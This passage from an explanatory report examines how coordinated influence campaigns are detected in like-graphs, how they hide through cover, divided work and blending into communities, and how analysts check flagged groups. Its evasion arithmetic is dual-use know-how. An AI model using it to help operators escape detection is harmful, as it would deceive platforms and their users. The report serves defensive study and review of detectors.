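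The guarantee also concerns how dense a group is, not whether it is a campaign. Suppose 1,000 football supporters each like 20 of the same 25 articles. Their group scores 2.92, so FRAUDAR would select it over the campaign, which scores 2.08.

Hooi and colleagues tested the method by adding 200 fake users and 200 fake products to Amazon review data with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. As cover, the fake users also reviewed unrelated products, chosen either at random or mostly from popular ones. In another version, the researchers added the fraudulent reviews to existing accounts, as if someone had hijacked them, so the accounts' genuine reviews served as cover. FRAUDAR's F1 was above 0.95 in every version once each account had reviewed about eight of the 200 fake products. An older method, SPOKEN, reached 0.9 only when there was no cover and the fraudulent reviews were denser. The tests with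 cover used one unrelated review for every fraudulent one, far less than in the lower rows of the table.

On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, the method found 4,031 accounts that followed most of the same 4,313 others. In a sample of those 4,031, 57% looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users and 25% of users with similar follower counts.

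When a campaign succeeds, real users start to like its articles, and their likes help hide it without any effort on its part. If 950 real users like an article along with the 50 campaign accounts, the Newman weight for sharing that article falls from 1/49 to 1/999, about a twentieth of what it was. Hooi and colleagues' weight falls much less, from 0.25 to 0.14. Hooi and colleagues also tested adding about five genuine links to the fake products for every fake one, and their results hardly changed.

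### What a campaign needs to achieve

Instead of adding cover, a campaign can have each account like only some of the campaign's articles. If each account likes a random fraction q of them, the average number of articles that two accounts both like falls in proportion to q², while the number of likes per article falls only in proportion to q. To get each article as many likes as before, the campaign needs 1/q times as many accounts.

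A campaign can hide only so much by varying which accounts like each article. If 50 campaign accounts like the same article, that creates 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 matches, one for each pair of accounts, whichever accounts they are. A campaign that needs 50 likes on each of 40 articles therefore creates 49,000 matches. Using more accounts spreads those matches over more pairs but doesn't reduce the total.

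The detection boundaries give a rough idea of how much spreading them out helps. The table uses the simplifying assumption that signal strength is proportional to the number of articles a pair shares. It also assumes a site with a fixed 10,000 accounts and a campaign that is one even group with independent scores. It shows two campaigns, one starting with a μ of 3 and the other with a μ of 8. The 26 campaigns in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* had averages as high as 14.75 under the uniform-account null model, so both starting points are realistic for a campaign that isn't hiding.

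| Share of articles each account likes | Accounts needed | Articles shared per pair | Starting at μ = 3 | Starting at μ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 40 | 3.00, easy | 8.00, easy |
| Half | 100 | 10 | 0.75, hard | 2.00, easy |
| A quarter | 200 | 2.5 | 0.19, impossible | 0.50, easy, but only for the sum test |
| A tenth | 500 | 0.4 | 0.03, impossible | 0.08, easy, but only for the sum test |

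The sum test adds up the scores of all pairs, so dividing the work among more accounts doesn't affect it. It detects only the stronger campaign, which it catches in every row. The eigenvalue test, which can also identify the accounts, stops detecting the weaker campaign when the number of accounts doubles and the stronger one when it quadruples. Small errors in the null model overwhelm the sum test on a real site, so both campaigns could probably evade these tests with 200 accounts.

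They would need more accounts to do this. If only a tenth of bought accounts work, as IntelEye's co-founder reported, a campaign that needs 200 working accounts instead of 50 would have to buy 2,000 instead of 500. If each working account also needs 40 unrelated likes as cover, the total rises from 2,000 likes to 8,000. The extra accounts also give the platform more registrations, devices and payments to investigate, although nobody has measured how much this helps.

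An operator who won't pay for more accounts has to accept less reach. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's invented Telegram channels largely escaped the semantic detector only after cutting their campaign posts from four a day to one. A campaign meant only to spread a mood avoids this limit because it doesn't need 50 likes on any one article.

### Hiding inside existing communities

Liking popular articles as cover hinders community tracking more than it hinders the comparison of pairs. Suppose 50 campaign accounts all like the same ten articles, which nobody else likes, and each also likes 40 football articles with 1,000 likes each. If an edge's weight is the number of articles two accounts both like, each campaign account's edges to the others have a total weight of 10 × 49 = 490, and its edges to football supporters total 40 × 999 = 39,960. Only about 1% of its edge weight connects it to the rest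 of the campaign.

Newman's weight raises that share to 20%, because each article adds 1 to an account's total weight, however many people like it. But the other 80% of the weight still goes to the supporters, so Louvain or Leiden would normally put the account with them.

If the 50 accounts are spread evenly over ten communities of 1,000 users, each community grows by 0.5%. An analyst who follows evolution paths would see no birth, merge or split, and probably wouldn't notice the growth. Searching again inside each community wouldn't help, because it would reveal at most five of the accounts and ignore their links to the other 45.

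This is an inference from the arithmetic of modularity, but there is a precedent in friendship networks. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) examined more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network. More than 70% of them had no friendships with other fake accounts, although detectors at the time relied on fake accounts befriending one another and forming tight groups. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fake accounts, which had about 135,000 friendships with one another and 9.8 million with real users. The friendships between fake accounts had formed at random points in the accounts' lives, which suggests that they were accidental.

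The fake accounts behaved differently from real ones. Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. The fake accounts' friends also rarely knew one another, whereas a typical person's friends include classmates or colleagues who are friends among themselves. The usual measure of how connected a user's friends are to each other was more than 60 times as high for real users as for fake ones. Simple thresholds on these behaviors caught 98.7% of the fake accounts in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. Renren used these thresholds to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

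A preference graph might contain a similar clue. The articles a real person likes often share readers, whereas articles liked at random as cover would have readers with little in common. Nobody seems to have tested this for likes, and accounts with a consistent invented personality would be harder to catch this way than Renren's spammers. Evidence from fraud detection suggests that fraudulent accounts commonly blend in with genuine ones. According to *L2IR* (2026), the fraudulent accounts in two datasets had mostly genuine neighbours and resembled them closely, with an average similarity of at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

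An analyst who suspects hidden accounts could leave popular articles out of the graph. Without the football articles, the campaign accounts in the example would be connected only to one another. Leaving out popular articles also removes many of the connections between ordinary users, and it stops working once a campaign's own articles become popular. The analyst could instead search for dense groups of users and articles, as FRAUDAR does, which doesn't require each account to belong to a single community.

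*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulation, bots imitating the structure of human social networks made both text-based and graph-based detectors perform substantially worse.

### Abrupt changes in an account's habits

An account that alternates between cover and campaign work may change its behaviour more sharply than a person does. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested whether such changes can identify campaign accounts. One of their examples is @TEN_GOP, a Russian troll account on Twitter that switched suddenly between ordinary-looking activity and repetitive patterns.

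Their method works as follows.

1. Write an account's history as a string of symbols, with one letter for each post, repost or reply and marks for long pauses. Record separately whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, media or mentions.
2. Start a new session after any pause longer than an hour.
3. Measure how different each session is from the one before.
4. Sort the differences into ten ranges for actions and ten for content, which gives 20 numbers per account.
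5. Classify the account by comparing its 20 numbers with those of labelled accounts.

The most successful measure of difference on past campaigns uses file compression:

difference = [C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

C is the length of a string after compression, and s₁s₂ is the two sessions joined together. If each session compresses to 20 bytes and the joined string to 22, the second session adds little new information and the difference is 0.1. If the joined string compresses to 36 bytes, the difference is 0.8.

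In a separate test on bots in general, human accounts changed moderately from one stretch of activity to the next, while some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same influence campaign tended to change in similar ways, but each campaign had its own pattern.

The researchers tested the method on 32 past Twitter campaigns, using equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. Its average F1 was 0.88. On the same data, methods based on shared reposts, shared hashtags and synchronised activity scored 0.53, 0.56 and 0.76. The new method did best of the four on 24 campaigns. It scored 1.00 on one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign but 0.71 on the Qatari one, where the method based on synchronised activity did better.

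These results are less useful to an analyst facing an unknown campaign. The classifier judged each account by comparing it with the rest of the data for the same campaign, including the campaign's other members. The results therefore show that members resemble one another, but an analyst would need to know some members already to use the classifier. The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because they look for similar behaviour without learning from labelled members.

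The researchers also report that data on the ordinary accounts were sparse, because most did not post consistently in the weeks when the campaigns were active. Some of the difference could come from how the data were collected. At the same error rates, on a site with 100 campaign accounts and 9,900 others, the method would flag about 88 campaign accounts and 1,100 others.

The study includes one group of accounts that used a language model, the Fox8-23 bots, which wrote their posts with ChatGPT. The new method scored 0.94 on them, but methods based on shared reposts and on synchronised activity each scored 0.99. The bots varied the content of their posts more than people did, but this didn't hide their shared choices of what to repost.

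Ariyarathne and colleagues leave changes of topic for future work, although those would be the most useful for a preference graph. Suppose another platform names ten accounts in a takedown, each from a different community, and all ten start liking articles about a leaking dam in the same week. If 2% of similar users do so that week, the chance of all ten doing it independently is about 1 in 10^17, but it rises to 0.6% if the dam has just burst and 60% of similar users do so. A joint change of topic could therefore reveal coordination between accounts that share no community, provided the analyst takes the same precautions as with joint moves between communities.

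### Fake tastes in recommender systems

Researchers have studied imitation of tastes most directly in recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, films or posts. A shilling attack adds fake users whose recorded choices raise a target item's ranking. The fake users also need plausible choices of other items, so they face the same conflict between promoting the target and looking ordinary as campaign accounts in a preference graph.

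This conflict helped defenders for a long time. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025) report in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* that their attack combines strong promotion with realistic behaviour, which they say most earlier attacks could not do. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that a coordinated group of fake profiles promoted its target more effectively than earlier attacks and made representative detectors less effective. They conclude that defences may need to handle campaigns that adapt, as well as isolated fake profiles.

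Defenders have also started to use language models. *SemanticShield* (2025) combines the usual record of who chose which items with information about the items themselves. A small language model, fine-tuned for the task, then audits the choices of suspicious users. This could catch a profile whose choices look statistically normal but make little sense together. The paper reports that the approach works on real datasets against several kinds of attack.

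This record suggests that imitating human tastes convincingly is getting easier, but it does not apply directly to influence campaigns. An attack on a recommender succeeds when it changes the recommender's ranking, which may take only a few fake profiles. A campaign trying to make an article look popular to people needs a visible number of likes, which requires many accounts to like the same article.

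### Which signals survive

No published study appears to have tested imitation of tastes directly on an evolving preference graph. Hooi and colleagues added cover to static graphs, Yang and colleagues studied friendships, and Ariyarathne and colleagues studied habits without recording what the accounts chose. Iannucci and colleagues argue that separate layers protect against irrelevant actions, but their simulations varied the timing of accounts' activity, not their tastes. The labelled campaigns can't fill this gap, because they may be missing the accounts that hid best. Several entries in the table are therefore inferences.

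| Signal | Effect of imitation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity between two accounts | Lost with heavy cover | Arithmetic |
| Cosine similarity on TF-IDF weights | Weakened, less so if the cover is popular | Arithmetic |
| Number of shared articles and Newman's weight | Kept under cover, weakened if accounts divide the work or real users join in | Arithmetic |
| Overlap compared with chance | Weakened as accounts become busier | Arithmetic, on an idealised site |
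| Density of a group, weighted by item popularity | Kept under cover | Proof and tests by Hooi and colleagues, on static graphs |
| Total number of matches on the campaign's articles | Kept if each article needs the same support, but hard to use on a real site | Arithmetic |
| A community made up of campaign accounts | Lost if accounts blend into existing communities | Inferred from modularity, with a precedent in friendships on Renren |
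| Joint moves from one community to another | Lost if the accounts start in different communities | Inferred |
| Similar meaning of posts | Weakened when campaign posts are rare | Tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis with invented channels |
| Abrupt changes in habits | Possibly kept | Tests by Ariyarathne and colleagues on labelled campaigns, not on deliberate imitation |
| Joint changes of subject | Possibly kept | Inferred, untested |

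## Checking a flagged group before acting

The signals that still work despite imitation give an analyst a list of accounts to check. On a large site, most of those accounts can be innocent even if the detector rarely flags an innocent account. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 1,000 of them coordinated, and a detector finds 80% of the coordinated ones. The table shows the detector's precision at two false positive rates.

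| Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | Number of ordinary accounts flagged | Number of coordinated accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 800 | 21% |
| 16.6% | 165,834 | 800 | 0.5% |

In the experiment by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the semantic detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real Telegram channels when the campaign posted four times a day, and 16.6% when a campaign in borrowed voices posted once a day. These rates are only illustrative. The experiment had at most 195 real channels and three versions of each campaign, so 0.3% amounts to about two wrong flags. The rate among user accounts on another site could easily be several times higher or lower.

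The detector could wrongly flag at most 0.08% of ordinary accounts if half of the accounts it flags are to be coordinated. If nine in ten are to be coordinated, the limit falls to about 0.009%. An experiment with 195 channels can't measure error rates that low.

### Which channels the detector wrongly flagged

The errors fell unevenly across political perspectives. For the quiet campaign in borrowed voices, the semantic detector flagged these shares of the real channels:

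| Perspective | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

News aggregators republish stories from the same agencies, and state-aligned outlets repeat one another, so they look coordinated whether or not they follow a common plan. In a preference graph, people who like everything one newspaper publishes could also look coordinated.

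Which group is flagged most depends on the detector. During the Iran–Israel war, the lexical detector, which compares wording, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 56% of the aggregators, but only 8% of the Palestinian or Arab channels. An analyst who switched to this detector would have moved the Israeli channels from the bottom of the list to the top.

Some of the groups were very small. There were only eight Israeli channels, so 62.5% means five of them, and a detector with a true error rate of 31% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight. The study covered only English and Russian, and large Israeli outlets mostly publish in Hebrew on Telegram. Only two channels were from the American right.

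A channel also counted as "wrongly flagged" if it was simply not part of the invented campaign. The researchers started their collection from six channels, including Rybar, a Russian project. Kohanets reported for United24 Media that in February 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar that had produced content for coordinated disinformation. Some of the channels counted as errors may therefore have been part of real campaigns.

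### When a campaign persuades real users

A successful campaign creates another kind of false alarm, because the people it persuades start to resemble its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis observed this among simulated channels. They added each campaign channel to the sources of five ordinary channels. In each of two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 ordinary channels then wrote posts of their own repeating the campaign's story. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none repeated the story.

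In both runs, the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the story, but it also flagged about half of the channels that had not. With a group of only 15, the difference could be due to chance in either run.

Still, the same problem would arise in a preference graph, where a reader who starts to like a campaign's articles becomes linked to its accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, its changing position in the network and the direction of influence. A persuaded reader might have years of unrelated interests and like the campaign's articles only after the campaign's own accounts do. But an operator can buy old accounts and delay some of their likes, so this pattern doesn't prove an account innocent.

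### A review in five steps

The analyst should start with checks that need no private information, and ask for account records only if the group still looks suspicious.

| Step | What it can rule out | What could still explain the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the analysis with other windows and null models | A result that depends on one setting, or on shared daily routines | Shared taste |
| 2. Compare the group with ordinary groups of similar size and activity | Overlap that is normal for people that active, with those interests | An unusually close but honest group |
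| 3. Read the content | An obvious innocent reason, such as a fan club or an open campaign | Fake accounts that pose as supporters |
| 4. Look for independent evidence | Separate people who happen to make the same choices | An operator whose employer remains unknown |
| 5. Report errors by community | A low overall error rate that hides many errors in one community | Errors that nobody has discovered |

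Daily routines may explain a group that disappears under the account-activity null model, and a popular post may explain one that disappears under the item-virality model. But keeping only the groups that remain under every null model would discard many real campaigns.

The analyst should also try each null model on accounts nobody suspects. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* examined 71 sets of replies to posts, reposts and shared links under the account-activity model, and ordinary accounts averaged slightly above zero in all of them. A flagged group therefore needs to score above that average, not just above zero.

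Seven window lengths and four null models give 28 analyses. If their results were independent, there would be a 25% chance that at least one would produce a p-value below 0.01 for an innocent group. The analyst should therefore report all 28, including those in which the group did not appear.

Comparison groups need to be about as active as the flagged group because, as Silva and colleagues found, a degree of similarity that is surprising between two quiet accounts can be ordinary between two busy ones. They should also come from the same search, since a group that an algorithm selected for being tightly linked will nearly always look unusual beside randomly chosen accounts. Suppose the algorithm found 200 other communities of similar size, activity and interests, and three were at least as tightly linked as the flagged group. The flagged group would be in the top 2%, which would justify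 investigating it further but not accusing it.

Comparing a flagged group with ordinary users can completely change the conclusion. Pantè and colleagues studied supposed cooperation between thirteen states. When they added up the posts, links and hashtags that the states' accounts had in common, Russia, China and Iran seemed to be coordinating. After they compared individual accounts with ordinary users, no pair of those three states remained even a candidate for coordination.

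Reading the posts can reveal an innocent reason for the overlap, such as a columnist who has moved to another newspaper. It can also show whether the accounts admit to working together. But similar content does not establish a common operator, even when all the accounts belong to campaigns. *Highlights*, part of a study of a Russian operation by the social media analysis company Graphika, describes accounts from the Internet Research Agency and Russian military intelligence promoting the same leak about doping in sport, without evident coordination. In a report on the "Tech and Tariffs" operation, OpenAI noted that one account had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but judged that this was not enough to establish a connection.

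Language models can help people review a flagged group. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that summarise long threads for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. One reason to keep people in charge is that a reviewer's choice of model could affect who gets blamed. In one comparison in the survey, some older models labelled too little content as abusive, while others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much.

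Reporting errors by community helps reviewers check the detector as well as individual decisions. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary accounts, an error rate of 1%. If 400 of those accounts belong to a political community of 2,000 ordinary accounts, that community's error rate is 20%, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.6%. To estimate these rates, reviewers can investigate random samples from each community and record successful appeals. Reliably distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 430 ordinary accounts from each community.

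### Who holds evidence from outside the graph

A check is most useful when ordinary accounts with the same shared likes would usually pass it. Suppose 80% of coordinated accounts and 5% of ordinary ones would fail a check of their registration records. Keeping only the accounts that fail would reduce the list with 21% precision to 640 coordinated accounts and about 150 ordinary ones, raising its precision to 81%. The same check would raise the precision of the 0.5% list only to 7%. A second measure of shared likes would help much less, because the football supporters flagged by the first measure would probably be flagged again.

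Platforms keep records of the email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and devices that people used to register and log in. If 50 supposed strangers opened their accounts on one phone, a shared taste in articles cannot explain it. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, because a university or mobile network may route many users through the same one. Campaign operators, like anyone else, can also hide their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs). Outside researchers normally have no access to these records.

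AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, which is more direct evidence than anything in a graph of likes. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had it write work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery.

These records need careful interpretation too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or create a website could be innocent or part of a campaign. Operators may also exaggerate in reports to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators exposed in October took credit for events they had not caused.

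Each AI company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos with other companies' AI tools. If operators run an open model on their own computers, no AI company will have a record of their prompts.

Outside researchers can connect accounts across platforms. In May 2019, Facebook was about to remove a small Russian network of 16 accounts, four pages and one Instagram account, and gave their names to the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Starting from those names, DFRLab identified a much larger operation, which it described in *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019). By April 2020, investigators had found the operation's posts on more than 300 platforms and forums, according to Graphika's *The Techniques*. No single site's data could have revealed the whole operation.

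Researchers can also start an investigation themselves. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, uncovered a network of more than 330 fake accounts, which it describes in *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026). The report calls the network "likely connected to China", which leaves open who controlled it.

Companies can share leads in either direction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp. A platform that shares the names of suspicious accounts with an AI company can therefore learn whether that company has seen the people behind them.

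### What settled the Burke Institute case

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. Different kinds of evidence established different facts about the operation.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
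| Did the ChatGPT users supply the posts? | OpenAI found text they had generated on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | Yes |
| Where were they? | They wrote prompts in Russian, used VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian | Very likely in Russia |
| Was the institute's research its own? | 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies, some under the wrong author's name | Mostly not |
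| Did they work on other channels? | One user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of them in Russian | Yes |
| How were people in Israel involved? | A few real people there may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions | Unknown |

The usage records were the strongest evidence of the Russian origin. A preference graph might have grouped the accounts that did little except post the institute's articles, but an honest institute's publicity staff could show the same pattern. One article on the website called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", from a word for traffic light used in Russian and several other Slavic languages. This suggests the original was in a Slavic language, but doesn't show who wrote or published it.

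Outsiders can check the copied articles but have to rely on OpenAI's account of the prompts. Meta provided some corroboration when it disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic sites. Brandt adds that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

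### Matching the response to the evidence

The right response depends on how likely an account is to be coordinated and how much harm a mistake would do. If acting against a campaign account brings a benefit b, and acting against an innocent one does harm c, a platform should act only when the probability that the account belongs to the campaign is above

c/(b + c)

If wrongly removing an account does nine times as much harm as rightly removing one does good, the platform needs to be more than 90% sure that an account belongs to the campaign before removing it. Wrongly ignoring an account's likes when ranking articles does far less harm. If that harm is a quarter of the benefit of rightly ignoring them, a probability above 20% is enough. These ratios are judgements. Under them, the list with 21% precision could justify ignoring likes but not removing accounts, because removing everyone on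 it would mean removing almost four innocent accounts for every campaign account.

| What the analyst has | Reasonable response | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious result | Watch the group and collect new data | Some loss of privacy |
| A group that stands out from similar ordinary groups in several analyses | Reduce amplification, by leaving its likes out of rankings and recommendations | Less influence over what others see |
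| Independent evidence that the accounts are fake and share an operator | Remove them, give a reason and allow an appeal | Loss of the account |

Reducing amplification suits campaigns that try to make an article look popular, because it removes most of the effect of their likes and the platform can reverse it. It also gives investigators time to look for the operator. Waiting for proof before doing anything is risky, because an election may be over before they can identify one. The platform should remove only accounts that the independent evidence links to the operator, since readers whom a campaign persuaded aren't necessarily part of it. Even people who work for a campaign may not know it, as Antoniuk reported of the Russian front's local researchers.

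Political organising calls for the most caution, because lawful activists do many of the things a detector looks for. They share lists of articles, agree on hashtags and ask supporters to repost at a set time. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) studied accounts from a takedown that were linked to the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. Many openly declared their allegiance, and some called themselves "national accounts" and said they were building an alliance of followers to support the government. They encouraged "follow trains", in which users follow one another to become more visible. This creates a tightly connected group, even when its members are open about what they are doing.

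Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that people could use coordination detectors against legitimate communities, and advise against deploying any of the detectors they tested without human review. A government could, for example, present a graph of an opposition movement as proof of a foreign plot. A reviewer should ask what, if anything, the accounts' operators are hiding, since openly acknowledged coordination does not meet the definition of an influence campaign. A party slogan in the profiles isn't enough to show that a group is open about its coordination, because one operator can put it in 50 profiles. Likes alone can't show whether 50 people or one person runs those accounts, but registration and device records may.
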